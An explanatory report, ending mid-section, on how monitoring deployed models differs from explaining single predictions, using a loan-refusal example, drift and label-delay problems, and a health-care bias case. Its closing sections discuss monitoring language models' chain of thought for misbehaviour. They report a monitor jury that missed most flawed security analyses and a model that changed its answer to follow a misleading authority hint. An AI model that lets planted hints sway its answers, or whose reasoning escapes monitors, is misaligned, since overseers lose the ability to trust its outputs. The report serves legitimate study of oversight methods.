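# Monitoring a model and explaining a single prediction: how they differ, for interpretable and black-box models

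## The two questions, and a loan example

Monitoring and explanation address different questions about a machine-learning model that is already in use. Suppose a lender leaves its loan decisions to a model, and the model refuses an application. The applicant asks, "Why did you refuse me?" The lender's risk officer, who is responsible for every decision the model makes, asks, "Is the model still working?"

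The applicant is asking for a per-prediction explanation, an account of why a model gave one output for one input. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, mentions that she could use the answer to strengthen her next application, or to contest the decision if it was based on a mistake. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, starts from a similar refusal and adds that the applicant may want to know whether the decision was fair.

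Monitoring answers the risk officer's question, which is about many cases over time. It means collecting and analysing data on a model in use to see whether it still behaves as expected. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's risk framework, describes it as a check that "confirms a system is performing as intended". *Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, cites a more concrete description from the rules of the United Arab Emirates' central bank. The description doesn't mention individual applicants; it says a bank monitors a model to find out whether changes in the model's surroundings have affected its performance, stability, key assumptions or reliability.

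### Models, features and labels

A model is a rule that turns an input into an output. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, describe it as a fixed function with parameters, which are numbers set using earlier data. Each item of input, such as a loan applicant's debt or record of missed payments, is a feature. The output is a prediction, which people later check against the true outcome, called the label. For a loan, the label is whether the borrower repaid.

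Training sets a model's parameters. In supervised learning, an algorithm uses many past cases, each with its features and label, to produce a model that can predict the label of a new case. A decision rule then turns the prediction into an action. For example, a spam filter discards a message when the predicted chance of spam passes some threshold, and a lender can refuse anyone the model predicts will not repay.

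A model learns associations from its training data, and some of these may be accidents of that data. Lipton imagines a set of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A model trained on them may label every orange object a basketball, and it will still score well on other pictures from the same collection. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that explanations in this literature concern how a model works, not how the world works. So an explanation may show the applicant why the model refused her, but not whether or why she would have failed to repay.

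### Ana and the lender's decision tree

Real credit models run on fairly homely features. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, uses the average age of a person's accounts, her debt ratio and the number of her late payments, among others, as Lipton reports from the company's own technical paper. The lender in the example makes do with three, each of them a yes/no question:

- m: has the applicant missed a payment?
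- d: does she have high debt?
- j: has she been in her job only a short time?

The model refuses a loan if m is yes, or if d and j are both yes, and approves it otherwise. The three yes/no features have eight possible combinations, which are equally common among the lender's applicants.

| Missed payment (m) | High debt (d) | Short time in job (j) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | refuse |
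| yes | yes | no | refuse (Ana) |
| yes | no | yes | refuse |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | no | approve |
| no | no | yes | approve |
| no | no | no | approve |

The model refuses five of the eight combinations (62.5%). Ana, the applicant from the opening, has missed a payment (m yes) and has high debt (d yes), but she has been in her job for years (j no). The model refuses her.

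The lender's model is a decision tree, which is a kind of flowchart. It begins at a single point, the root. Every branching point tests one feature, and each branch ends in a leaf that holds a prediction. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, build into their definition that every input follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf, and that no path tests the same feature twice. Here is the lender's tree, with debt at the root:

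```
High debt (d)?
├── yes: Missed payment (m)?
│        ├── yes: REFUSE   <- Ana
│        └── no:  Short time in job (j)?
│                 ├── yes: REFUSE
│                 └── no:  APPROVE
└── no:  Missed payment (m)?
         ├── yes: REFUSE
         └── no:  APPROVE
```

Ana's path has two steps. Her debt is high, so she goes down the upper branch. She has also missed a payment, so she lands on "refuse". Her time in the job doesn't affect the decision, because her path ends before the tree tests it.

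### Neural networks and black boxes

A neural network computes its prediction by arithmetic. It consists of small units arranged in layers, and each layer passes its results to the next. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. Training sets the weights and constants.

With yes as 1 and no as 0, a single unit can apply the lender's rule by calculating 2m + d + j − 2 and refusing the loan if the result is zero or more. Ana's total is 2 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 1, so the unit refuses her, as the tree does, and it also agrees with the tree on the other seven combinations. Anyone can check that sum on paper, but nobody can do the same for a network of realistic size, with several layers and thousands of parameters whose effects do not simply add up. GPT-3, an early large language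 model from OpenAI, had 175 billion parameters.

People call such a network a black box. Rudin uses the phrase for either a function too complicated for any human to understand or one that its owner keeps secret, and the two senses are easy to confuse. Her standard example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial model that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release.

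Complexity and secrecy can occur separately. If the lender never publishes its small tree, the tree is a black box to Ana, though she could follow it in ten seconds if she saw it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that a large language model's future behaviour is hard to assess even when its developer has released every weight. A law that forced lenders to publish their models would therefore help Ana if the lender used a simple tree, but would help her little if it used a neural network.

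### Kinds of explanation

An explanation can come from two places. One is the model itself, if its builders gave it a form that a person can follow. Such a model is inherently interpretable, and small decision trees are the usual example. The *Decision Trees* page in the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, calls the tree a "white box" for this reason and names the neural network as a black box. Rudin cautions that no single definition of interpretability will fit every field, and treats it as a matter of degree. Her spectrum has models in which people understand how all the variables jointly relate to one another at one end and, towards the other, models with only a light constraint on their form, such as that the output must rise whenever one particular feature rises.

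The other source is a separate method applied to the model after training, which produces a post-hoc explanation. The lender can leave the model as it is, so it gives up no predictive accuracy to get the explanation. Post-hoc methods can also be used on a decision tree, but a small tree doesn't need them. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) makes the same division, listing post-hoc methods and inherently interpretable components under separate headings.

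Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A per-prediction explanation, often called "local" in the literature, covers a single case, such as Ana's. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, contrasts local explanations with global methods, which describe a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. "The model refuses everyone who has missed a payment" is a global statement about the lender's tree. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect global explanations to interest mainly developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to interest the customer asking about her own credit decision.

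Global explanation differs from monitoring, though the two are easy to confuse because both go beyond a single case. The drawing of the tree above is about as complete as a global explanation can be, but it contains no information about who applied last month or which of those applicants repaid.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about software that processes human language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities of explanations that other authors had often confused. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. Suppose the lender writes to Ana that it refused her because her income is too low. This explanation is plausible, since lenders do care about income, but it is unfaithful because the model has no income feature. Ana can't tell from the letter that the explanation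 is unfaithful.

An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. Presumably hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, so more of them survived. "Low risk, because the patient has asthma" would be a faithful explanation of that prediction, but most doctors would think it absurd. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are convincing but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who reads an explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and mistakes it for the model's actual reasoning.

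### Where the debate comes from, and two unsettled words

Rudin traces research on interpretable models back to at least the early 1990s, but the present debate is more recent. Lipton (2016) asked what researchers meant when they called a model interpretable in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. A magazine version followed in 2018. Rudin's paper circulated that same year and appeared in its final form in 2019. Its title is an instruction to stop explaining black boxes where the stakes are high, and much of the later literature supports or opposes that position.

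Lipton complained in 2016 that "interpretability" had no formal technical meaning, and ten years later people still use the word in several senses. Zhong finds three positions in the literature. Some authors hold that a model must be interpretable before it can be explainable. Others hold that explainable models are interpretable by default, but that some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. A third group uses the two words interchangeably, as Jacovi and Goldberg say they do.

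People who work with these methods are similarly divided. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists from companies and universities. Seven considered "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeable, while the rest distinguished between them. Ten of the 15 associated explainability with accounting for a model's output, regardless of what happens inside the model, and ten associated interpretability with understanding the model's internals.

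Official bodies don't agree either. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it got there, while NIST uses the terms the other way round. Gambhir and colleagues, who are physicists, use "explainability" to mean connecting a model to what scientists already know about the subject. They conclude that models can easily be interpretable without being explainable, and that the reverse does not in general occur. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that every inherently interpretable model is explainable, but not every explainable model is inherently interpretable. Each claim is sensible under its own definitions, but a reader who applies it to the other paper's definitions will get the relationship backwards.

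In this report, "interpretable" describes only models and means that a person can follow the model's own computation. An "explanation" is an account of what a model did, whether someone reads it off the model or a post-hoc method produces it. "Explainable" appears only in titles and quotations, because post-hoc methods can produce some explanation for almost any model, so calling a model explainable tells readers very little about it.

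## What monitoring observes

The lender's risk officer has to decide what "working" means before she can check whether the model still works. She might require that at least 85% of approved applicants repay, that the refusal rate stay near 62.5%, and that neither figure vary much between customer groups. She then picks a baseline to compare later months with, which can be the lender's test data from before launch or data from an early period of use when the model performed acceptably.

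From then on, the lender's software logs the features and the decision for every application, and adds the outcome when it arrives. At regular intervals it takes the latest batch of cases, called a window, and computes the same measures on it as on the reference period. If a measure differs between the two by more than a set threshold, the software sends an alert and somebody investigates. Depending on the cause, the lender may repair a broken data feed, retrain the model on newer cases, go back to an earlier version or take the model out of use.

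*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. The review covers 94 sources, from conference papers to the websites of monitoring tools. It found that software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the setup and investigation. The most common difficulty, reported in 31 sources, was tracing a fault to the part of the system that caused it. People monitor things such as response times and missing data and, in some systems, the features that drive the predictions or a language model's written reasoning.

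### Accuracy, calibration and subgroups

The most direct measures compare predictions with outcomes. Suppose the lender ran a trial before launch. For one month it approved all 400 applicants, 50 with each of the eight combinations of features, and waited to see who repaid. Half defaulted, meaning they failed to repay. The tree would have refused 250 applicants, including 185 of the 200 who defaulted.

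Accuracy is the share of predictions that turn out right. The tree would have refused 185 people who defaulted and approved 135 who repaid, so it was right in 320 of 400 cases, or 80%.

Accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is rare. If one card payment in a hundred is fraudulent, a model that never flags fraud is 99% accurate. The F1 score avoids this problem by combining precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real (here 185 of 250 refusals, or 74%), and recall is the share of real cases that the model flags (185 of 200 defaulters, or 92.5%). F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.82 for the tree and would be 1 for a perfect model.

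Calibration applies to predictions expressed as probabilities. Of the 150 trial applicants the tree would have approved, 15 defaulted, so the lender might attach a 10% predicted chance of default to every approval. That prediction is well calibrated as long as about 10% of approved applicants default. If 30 of the next 150 default, the actual rate is 20%, twice the prediction, even though the tree has not changed.

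An overall figure can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 100 of the 150 approved applicants live in the city, where 5 default, and 50 live in the country, where 10 default. The overall rate is 10%, as the lender predicted. But the prediction is twice the true rate for city applicants and half the true rate for country applicants. The risk officer will notice this only if she computes the rate for each group separately.

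### Input drift and concept drift

X stands for an applicant's features and Y for the label. P(X) describes how common each combination of features is, and P(Y|X) describes how likely each label is for applicants with given features. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) defines input drift, which it calls feature drift, as a change in P(X), and concept drift as a change in P(Y|X).

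The lender can test for input drift without waiting for outcomes. In the reference period, half of all applicants had missed a payment. Suppose 240 of this month's 400 applicants have missed one. If nothing had changed, the risk officer would expect about 200, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. The count is four standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 months. If she has set the alert threshold at three standard deviations, the software sends an alert. If debt and time in the job are distributed as before, the tree now refuses 280 applicants instead of 250, which raises the refusal rate from 62.5% to 70%.

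A test like this measures how confident the lender can be that something changed, not how much the change matters. A lender with 40,000 applications a month would get the same four standard deviations if the share with a missed payment rose from 50% to 51%. Naveed and colleagues list this oversensitivity at large scale as an unsolved problem in drift detection.

Concept drift can occur while the inputs stay the same. Suppose interest rates rise sharply, and applicants with high debt, no missed payments and a long-held job now repay seven times out of ten instead of nine. The tree still approves them, and just as many apply, so a test on the inputs finds no change. The lender needs repayment outcomes to detect the drift. Only two of the 94 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review monitor concept drift, the fewest for any property the review counted.

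### Late and missing labels

Outcomes are hard to get in time. Leest and colleagues give the example of loan default, which may come to light only months after the decision. Fraud may surface only when a customer complains, and a company can't be sure that a customer has left until she has been inactive for a while. By the time the outcomes are known, the model may have been making bad decisions for months.

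Naveed and colleagues describe production labels that "arrive late, never, or are removed by corrective action". A lender removes labels when it acts on the tree's decisions. It refuses applicants with five of the eight combinations of features, so it never learns whether those applicants, including Ana, would have repaid. In the trial, the tree would have wrongly refused 65 people who repaid. Ordinary monitoring can count the bad loans the lender made, but it would not reveal any of these wrongful refusals.

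Engineers often track input drift and data quality as substitutes for performance, but according to Leest and colleagues, these measures correlate only weakly with actual performance losses.

### Estimating performance without current labels

A better substitute would be to estimate the model's current accuracy from old labelled cases and new unlabelled ones. Two well-known methods do this, but they can give different estimates, as in the month with 240 missed payments.

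The rise has at least two possible explanations. More of the applicants may really have missed payments, or the feed from the credit bureau may have failed, so that the lender's software recorded "yes" for 40 people who had never missed one. The lender's table of features looks the same in both cases.

Importance weighting weights the labelled reference cases so that their mix of features matches that of the new window. In the trial, 200 of the 400 applicants had missed a payment, compared with 240 of 400 in the new window. Each trial applicant with a missed payment therefore counts 1.2 times, and each of the others counts 0.8 times. The tree correctly classified 150 of the 200 with a missed payment and 170 of the 200 without. Its estimated current accuracy is (1.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 170) ÷ 400 = 79%.

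Optimal transport pairs each new case with a reference case so that the total difference in features is as small as possible. Each new case then takes its partner's label. Since the trial had only 200 applicants with a missed payment, 40 of this month's 240 are paired with applicants who hadn't missed one. A quarter of such people defaulted in the trial, so the tree's refusal would be right for about 10 of the 40. The estimate is 150 + 136 + 10 = 296 correct decisions out of 400, or 74%.

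| Reason for the rise | True accuracy | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More applicants missed payments | 79% | 79% | 74% |
| The data feed failed | 74% | 79% | 74% |

Importance weighting is right if the applicants changed and P(Y|X) stayed the same. Optimal transport is right if the feed failed, because a recording error doesn't change anyone's ability to repay. The lender has to know what caused the drift to choose between them, and can't determine that from the features alone.

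Leest and colleagues found the same pattern on real data. Their model, built from many decision trees, predicts which subscribers to a music-streaming service will fail to renew (churn). They simulated a change in behaviour by oversampling users who listened less, and a data fault by setting the activity features to zero for a random half of the cases, as happens when a failed "join" leaves users unmatched with their listening records. A third scenario combined the two. In each, they estimated the model's F1 score and compared it with the actual score. The table gives the average size of the error over 30 draws, alongside the error from a baseline that assumes F1 had not changed.

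| What changed | Guess of no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting was almost exact when behaviour changed. When the join failed, it was worse than guessing, because many users with a recorded activity of zero were still listening and the method gave them the high churn rate of people who had stopped. Optimal transport did well only when the join failed. When behaviour changed and the join failed at the same time, which seems likely enough in a real company, the lender's equivalent of doing nothing beat both methods.

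Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both kinds of change on the labelled reference data. Their method copies the fault onto the reference cases using records that a data system can keep, such as a flag for every failed join. It then weights those cases using only data that the fault did not affect. In a larger set of churn experiments with missing features, the method's average error in estimated F1 was 0.068, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting and 0.112 for assuming no change. Results were mixed on loan data from the American company LendingClub. With missing features, the method's error in estimated accuracy was 0.015, compared with 0.067 for assuming no change, but its error in estimated F1 was slightly higher (0.034 against 0.029).

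These experiments used simulated faults, and most assumed that the lender or streaming service had already identified each fault. Leest and colleagues also followed the churn model through twelve weeks of data, with labels arriving after 37 days. In week 6 the join failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have gained little, while a less obvious fault in the payment data did more damage. In week 8 the model's performance dropped sharply and the new method missed it. The churn rate had nearly doubled since the week before, and the researchers could not establish why. Concept drift would produce this pattern, and an estimate that relies on old labels cannot detect it.

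### Combining a few true labels with many predicted ones

If the lender can obtain even a few current labels, it no longer has to assume that P(Y|X) is fixed. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small number of true labels with a large number that another model predicts. Predicted labels are cheap but may be systematically wrong, so the method uses the true ones to measure and correct the error:

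estimated error rate = error rate on unlabelled cases, judged by predicted labels + (error rate on labelled cases, judged by true labels − error rate on labelled cases, judged by predicted labels)

Suppose the lender has 300 recent cases without outcomes and 20 with them. The tree disagrees with the predicted labels on 12% of the 300. Among the 20, it disagrees with the true labels in 4 cases (20%) and with the predicted labels in 3 (15%). The predicted labels understate the tree's error rate by 5 percentage points on those 20 cases, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 5% = 17%. The full method also uses recent data to judge how informative the predicted labels are and adjusts how heavily it relies on them.

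An estimate from so few labels is uncertain, so the monitor computes a lower bound on the model's average error since launch and an upper bound on its error in the reference period. It raises an alarm only when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance the user chooses. Zhang and colleagues prove that this limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring runs and however bad the predicted labels are. In most of their experiments they set the limit at 25%, which is fairly high.

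They tested the method on an image classifier, with one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each time step, and made the images gradually noisier. The classifier's average error crossed the permitted limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor with only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor without true labels never raised one. In a second test, a small language model began to receive harder questions. Its error crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with the predicted labels and about step 530 without them.

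The predicted labels cut 30 to 40 steps from a delay of 200 or more. Better predicted labels shortened the delay further. With labels from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model than the one under test, the average alarm in the language-model test came at about step 450.

The lender faces another obstacle because the method requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of current cases, and the lender only gets labels from people it approves. It would have to approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom the tree would refuse, as in the trial, and then wait months for the result.

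### Evidence from live use

Both of these 2026 papers tested their methods on existing datasets. It's harder to find out how well monitoring works in companies that depend on it. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. Forty-five of these give no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine test the monitoring in live production.

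Most of the 45 are websites for monitoring tools, so it isn't surprising that they lack experiments. Some give usage figures instead. One company claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and another claims to have monitored over 10 billion predictions. These figures don't show how many failures the monitors catch. The review also excluded methods that had only benchmark results and no link to practitioners or real deployments, so its counts describe the monitoring that companies use or sell better than they describe academic research. There is little evidence that the monitoring in this group works, but that doesn't show that it fails.

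Coverage is also incomplete. Naveed and colleagues divide a system into five layers, from data preparation to the business that uses the predictions. None of the sources covers all five, and only eight cover four. A lender might therefore track its model's inputs closely and still not notice that its staff have begun to ignore the model's decisions.

### A harm that appeared only in the aggregate

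The best-known case in which analysing many predictions revealed a serious harm comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that gives patients risk scores to help hospitals choose whom to enrol in programmes of extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this type assess about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors were asked to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

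The researchers had the scores, the inputs and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They compared the health of the two groups at the same score, which is a calibration check by subgroup. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. In a simulation that removed this gap, Black patients' share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

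The cause was the choice of label. The algorithm's developers wanted to identify the patients who most needed care, but trained it to predict the cost of care. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had worse access to treatment. The algorithm therefore predicted lower costs for them and gave them lower scores.

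Routine monitoring against the algorithm's own label, cost, would have missed this. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for instance, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The harm became visible only when outside researchers, who had unusually good access to data, compared the scores with the patients' health.

Finding the cause allowed the researchers to address it. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to test a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. A later paper, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets*, addressed the same problem with a measure designed to detect a biased label early. With a sample of only 1,024 patients,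 the measure identified the least biased of three candidate labels.

Explaining individual scores would probably not have revealed the harm. The algorithm's inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. A faithful explanation of one Black patient's score might list her diabetes, her two prescriptions and her low medical bills last year. These are sensible reasons to predict a certain cost, and a White patient's explanation would look much the same. Neither explanation would show that the Black patient was sicker, because the algorithm never computed how sick anyone was. A doctor who read hundreds of such explanations might have noticed how much past costs mattered and wondered whether cost was the right thing to predict, but she would have needed the health records of many patients from both groups to confirm her suspicion.

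## Why neither answers the other's question

The loan example shows that the gap between monitoring and explanation is general, even if the harm in the hospital case might be blamed on one badly chosen label. Two models can match on every overall figure but refuse Ana for different reasons, and a model's accuracy can fall while all its reasons stay the same.

### Same figures, different reasons

Suppose the lender is considering a rival to its tree. The tree refuses an applicant if m is yes, or if d and j are both yes. The rival swaps the roles of m and j, so it refuses if j is yes, or if d and m are both yes.

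Outcomes in the lender's trial were probabilistic. For this comparison, suppose they are certain, and that an applicant defaults whenever she has missed a payment (m) or has been in her job only a short time (j).

| m | d | j | True outcome | Tree | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | default | refuse | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | default | refuse (Ana) | refuse (Ana) |
| yes | no | yes | default | refuse | refuse |
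| yes | no | no | default | refuse | approve |
| no | yes | yes | default | refuse | refuse |
| no | yes | no | repay | approve | approve |
| no | no | yes | default | approve | refuse |
| no | no | no | repay | approve | approve |

Each model refuses five of the eight combinations, or 62.5%. Each also makes one mistake, approving a group that goes on to default, so both are 87.5% accurate. For each, precision is 100%, recall is five out of six, and one in three approved applicants defaults. A risk officer with only these figures has no reason to prefer either model.

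Both models refuse Ana, but only the rival would change its decision if she cleared her debt. The tree refuses anyone with a missed payment, while the rival refuses people with a missed payment and a long-held job only if they also have high debt. Ana may be about to spend her savings on that debt, and she can't learn from the accuracy and refusal rates whether it would help.

If Ana cleared the debt, the rival would approve her, but she would still default, because everyone with a missed payment does in this example.

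Real models seldom match this neatly, but many datasets allow a large number of models with nearly equal accuracy. A lender therefore can't infer the reasons behind a model's predictions from its good accuracy.

### Same reasons, different performance

Now suppose the lender keeps its tree but the economy changes. Missed payments and short job tenure stop mattering on their own, and an applicant defaults only if she has high debt and is new in her job (d and j together).

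The tree is still right to refuse the two combinations with both d and j. It is also right about all three combinations it approves. But it wrongly refuses the other three, including Ana's, so its accuracy falls from 87.5% to 62.5%. (That this equals the refusal rate is a coincidence.)

The same people apply as before, and the tree's decisions are the same. If Ana asks why she was refused, the faithful answer is still that she missed a payment, even though refusing her is now the wrong decision.

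This is concept drift, and better explanations would not reveal it. An explanation depends on the model and the input, whereas accuracy also depends on the label. If only the labels change, every explanation stays the same. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) make the same point with a linear model. When the true weights change after training, the inputs, predictions and explanations all keep their old distributions, but nothing guarantees how well the model performs.

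The risk officer is responsible for detecting the fall in accuracy, but the loan outcomes she normally sees would mislead her, because they improve as the model gets worse. Before the change, one in three approved applicants defaulted. Afterwards none do, because the tree's only mistakes now are refusing applicants who would have repaid.

### Logs, alerts and global explanations

The lender already logs every application and decision, and with only eight combinations, that log would show the difference between the tree and its rival. Anyone could look up applicants with a missed payment, low debt and a long-held job, and see that the tree refuses them. But they would be using old cases to work out what the model would have done if Ana's details had been different, which is a way of constructing an explanation rather than checking whether the model works.

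It also works only if such applicants exist. Thirty yes/no features have more than a billion combinations, and most will never appear in any log. Ana's own entry contains only her three answers and the word "refuse", all of which she already knew.

An alert about one odd case is easier to mistake for an explanation because it concerns a single applicant. Suppose the lender's software flags Ana's application because her file lists 70 years in her present job. The alert is useful, since somebody probably mistyped the number. But the tree never tested her time in the job, so the error played no part in her refusal. The software only compared her file with other people's files, while an explanation of the refusal has to connect her features to the model's decision.

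The drawing of the lender's tree contains no data about applicants, but some other global explanations depend on such data. In the trial, the tree would have refused 250 people, 200 of whom had missed a payment. "Missed payments account for 80% of refusals" describes the tree as applied to those applicants. If the risk officer recalculates that percentage every month and compares it with the reference period, she is monitoring, even though each month's figure summarises explanations.

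### Monitoring the explanations

Suppose this month only 150 of the 400 applicants have missed a payment, but 100 others have both high debt and a new job. The tree refuses 250 people, so the refusal rate hasn't changed, but the share of refusals involving a missed payment has dropped from 80% to 60%.

Mougan and colleagues call such a change explanation shift and propose monitoring for it using feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its share in one prediction. They use attributions called Shapley values, which add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. Two cases with different predictions must therefore have different attributions. Two cases with the same prediction can also have different attributions, because one feature can contribute more and another less while the total stays the same. Monitoring attributions can therefore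 detect some changes that monitoring predictions would miss.

The method has three steps:

1. Calculate attributions for a set of reference cases and for a batch of new ones.
2. Train a second, simple model to tell, from a case's attributions alone, which set it came from.
3. Test the second model on cases kept out of its training. If it does no better than guessing, there is no sign that the original model's reasons have changed. If it does much better, they have, and its weights show which features are responsible.

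In one experiment, the researchers gradually increased the correlation between two features while keeping each feature's distribution the same. In another, they trained an income-prediction model only on data from White Americans, then mixed in growing numbers of people from another group. A good detector's output should rise steadily with the size of the change, so the table gives the correlation between output and size of change, where 1 is perfect.

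| What the detector compares | Two features become correlated | A new group appears |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Predictions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Inputs, one feature at a time | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Attributions revealed the changed correlation far better than single-feature tests did, but hardly better than the predictions did. When a new group appeared, the simple test on inputs did just as well as attributions. On this evidence, sensitivity isn't a strong reason to prefer attributions.

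The main advantage of testing attributions is that it picks out changes that affect the model's output. A feature the model never uses always has an attribution of zero, so a change in that feature sets off a test on inputs but not a test on attributions. The method also helps locate the cause of a change. For an income model trained on Californians in 2014, the attributions for Californians in 2018 were close to the originals. Those for Puerto Rico differed most, mainly because of the place-of-birth feature.

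Explanation shift answers part of the risk officer's question, but it can't detect concept drift, as Mougan and colleagues acknowledge. Although each attribution explains one prediction, the method uses the attributions as data about the whole batch, so an applicant learns nothing about her own case from the comparison.

### Written reasoning as explanation and as evidence

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose the lender replaces its tree with such a model, which writes two pages about Ana and then refuses her. Ana can read the pages as an explanation. The risk officer can have another language model search the pages from every application for signs that an applicant's neighbourhood influenced the decision.

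Ana needs the text to be faithful, while the risk officer needs it to be monitorable, meaning that her monitor can detect from what it is shown whether neighbourhood influenced the decision. Two pages that misdescribe how the model weighed Ana's debt might still mention her neighbourhood, which is enough for the monitor. Or the pages might be fully accurate but too technical for the monitor to judge.

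The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability more broadly, as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. To judge this, people can use evidence from the system's actions and outputs as well as its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring written reasoning for intent to misbehave, but warned that this misses some misbehaviour and that future changes in how companies develop models could make it less useful.

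Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, separate four properties that people tend to run together:

| Property | Question | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can an observer see the reasoning text? | The text itself |
| Faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation behind the answer? | Tests of the model's internals, causal ones where possible |
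| Monitorability | Can a given monitor detect a stated behaviour? | The monitor's accuracy on new cases, against a baseline |
| Localizability | Can researchers find a compact part of the model that controls the behaviour? | Interventions on that part |

A company that publishes its model's reasoning has shown only that the reasoning is visible. Li and colleagues ran two case studies to show that evidence for one of the other properties doesn't establish the rest.

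#### A monitor that failed

The first study used 200 tasks in which a model examined computer code for security flaws. The researchers wanted evidence that the model's stated reasoning was related to its answers. They looked at its activations, which are the numbers that units in the network pass to one another, and found a pattern associated with the step in the written analysis where the model identifies a flaw. When they suppressed this pattern, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. Suppressing the original pattern also removed the step from 13 of the 27 analyses that had contained it.

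These effects are modest, and the result for verdicts narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). Li and colleagues describe the effects as causal evidence relevant to faithfulness, but do not claim to have shown that the whole text is faithful.

A jury of three OpenAI models then served as the monitor. For each of 59 new tasks, the jury received the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer, and labeled the analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. It matched the human label 42% of the time, whereas always choosing "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time.

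The difference is about six cases, too few to conclude that the jury was worse than a fixed guess, but it was certainly no better. It did equally poorly against the baseline on two other models' analyses. Across all three models, it recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

For example, a model wrongly reported that a program could write past the end of its allotted memory. Its explanation was that the function that measures a piece of text stops at a null character and so underestimates the space that the copying functions need. The copying functions stop at the same character, so the flaw doesn't exist, but the jury unanimously accepted the claim.

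The jury had all the relevant material, and two people given the same material agreed with each other moderately well. The jury failed because it was not good enough at judging security analyses, so its failure is no evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful. If the researchers had blamed the reasoning text, they might have spent months making it longer and more explicit without fixing the problem.

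#### A monitor that succeeded

The second study used multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. On one question, a model correctly answered that a speech by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem concerned pilgrimages. When the question included the claim that a Stanford professor favoured the answer about trade routes, the model switched to that answer.

A monitor based on GPT-5.4 had to decide whether such a hint had changed the answer. It was right in all 22 test cases, half of which involved a changed answer. But it had the correct answers, and the final answer was wrong in exactly the cases where the hint had changed it. The monitor could therefore have scored 22 out of 22 by comparing each final answer with the correct one, without using the reasoning.

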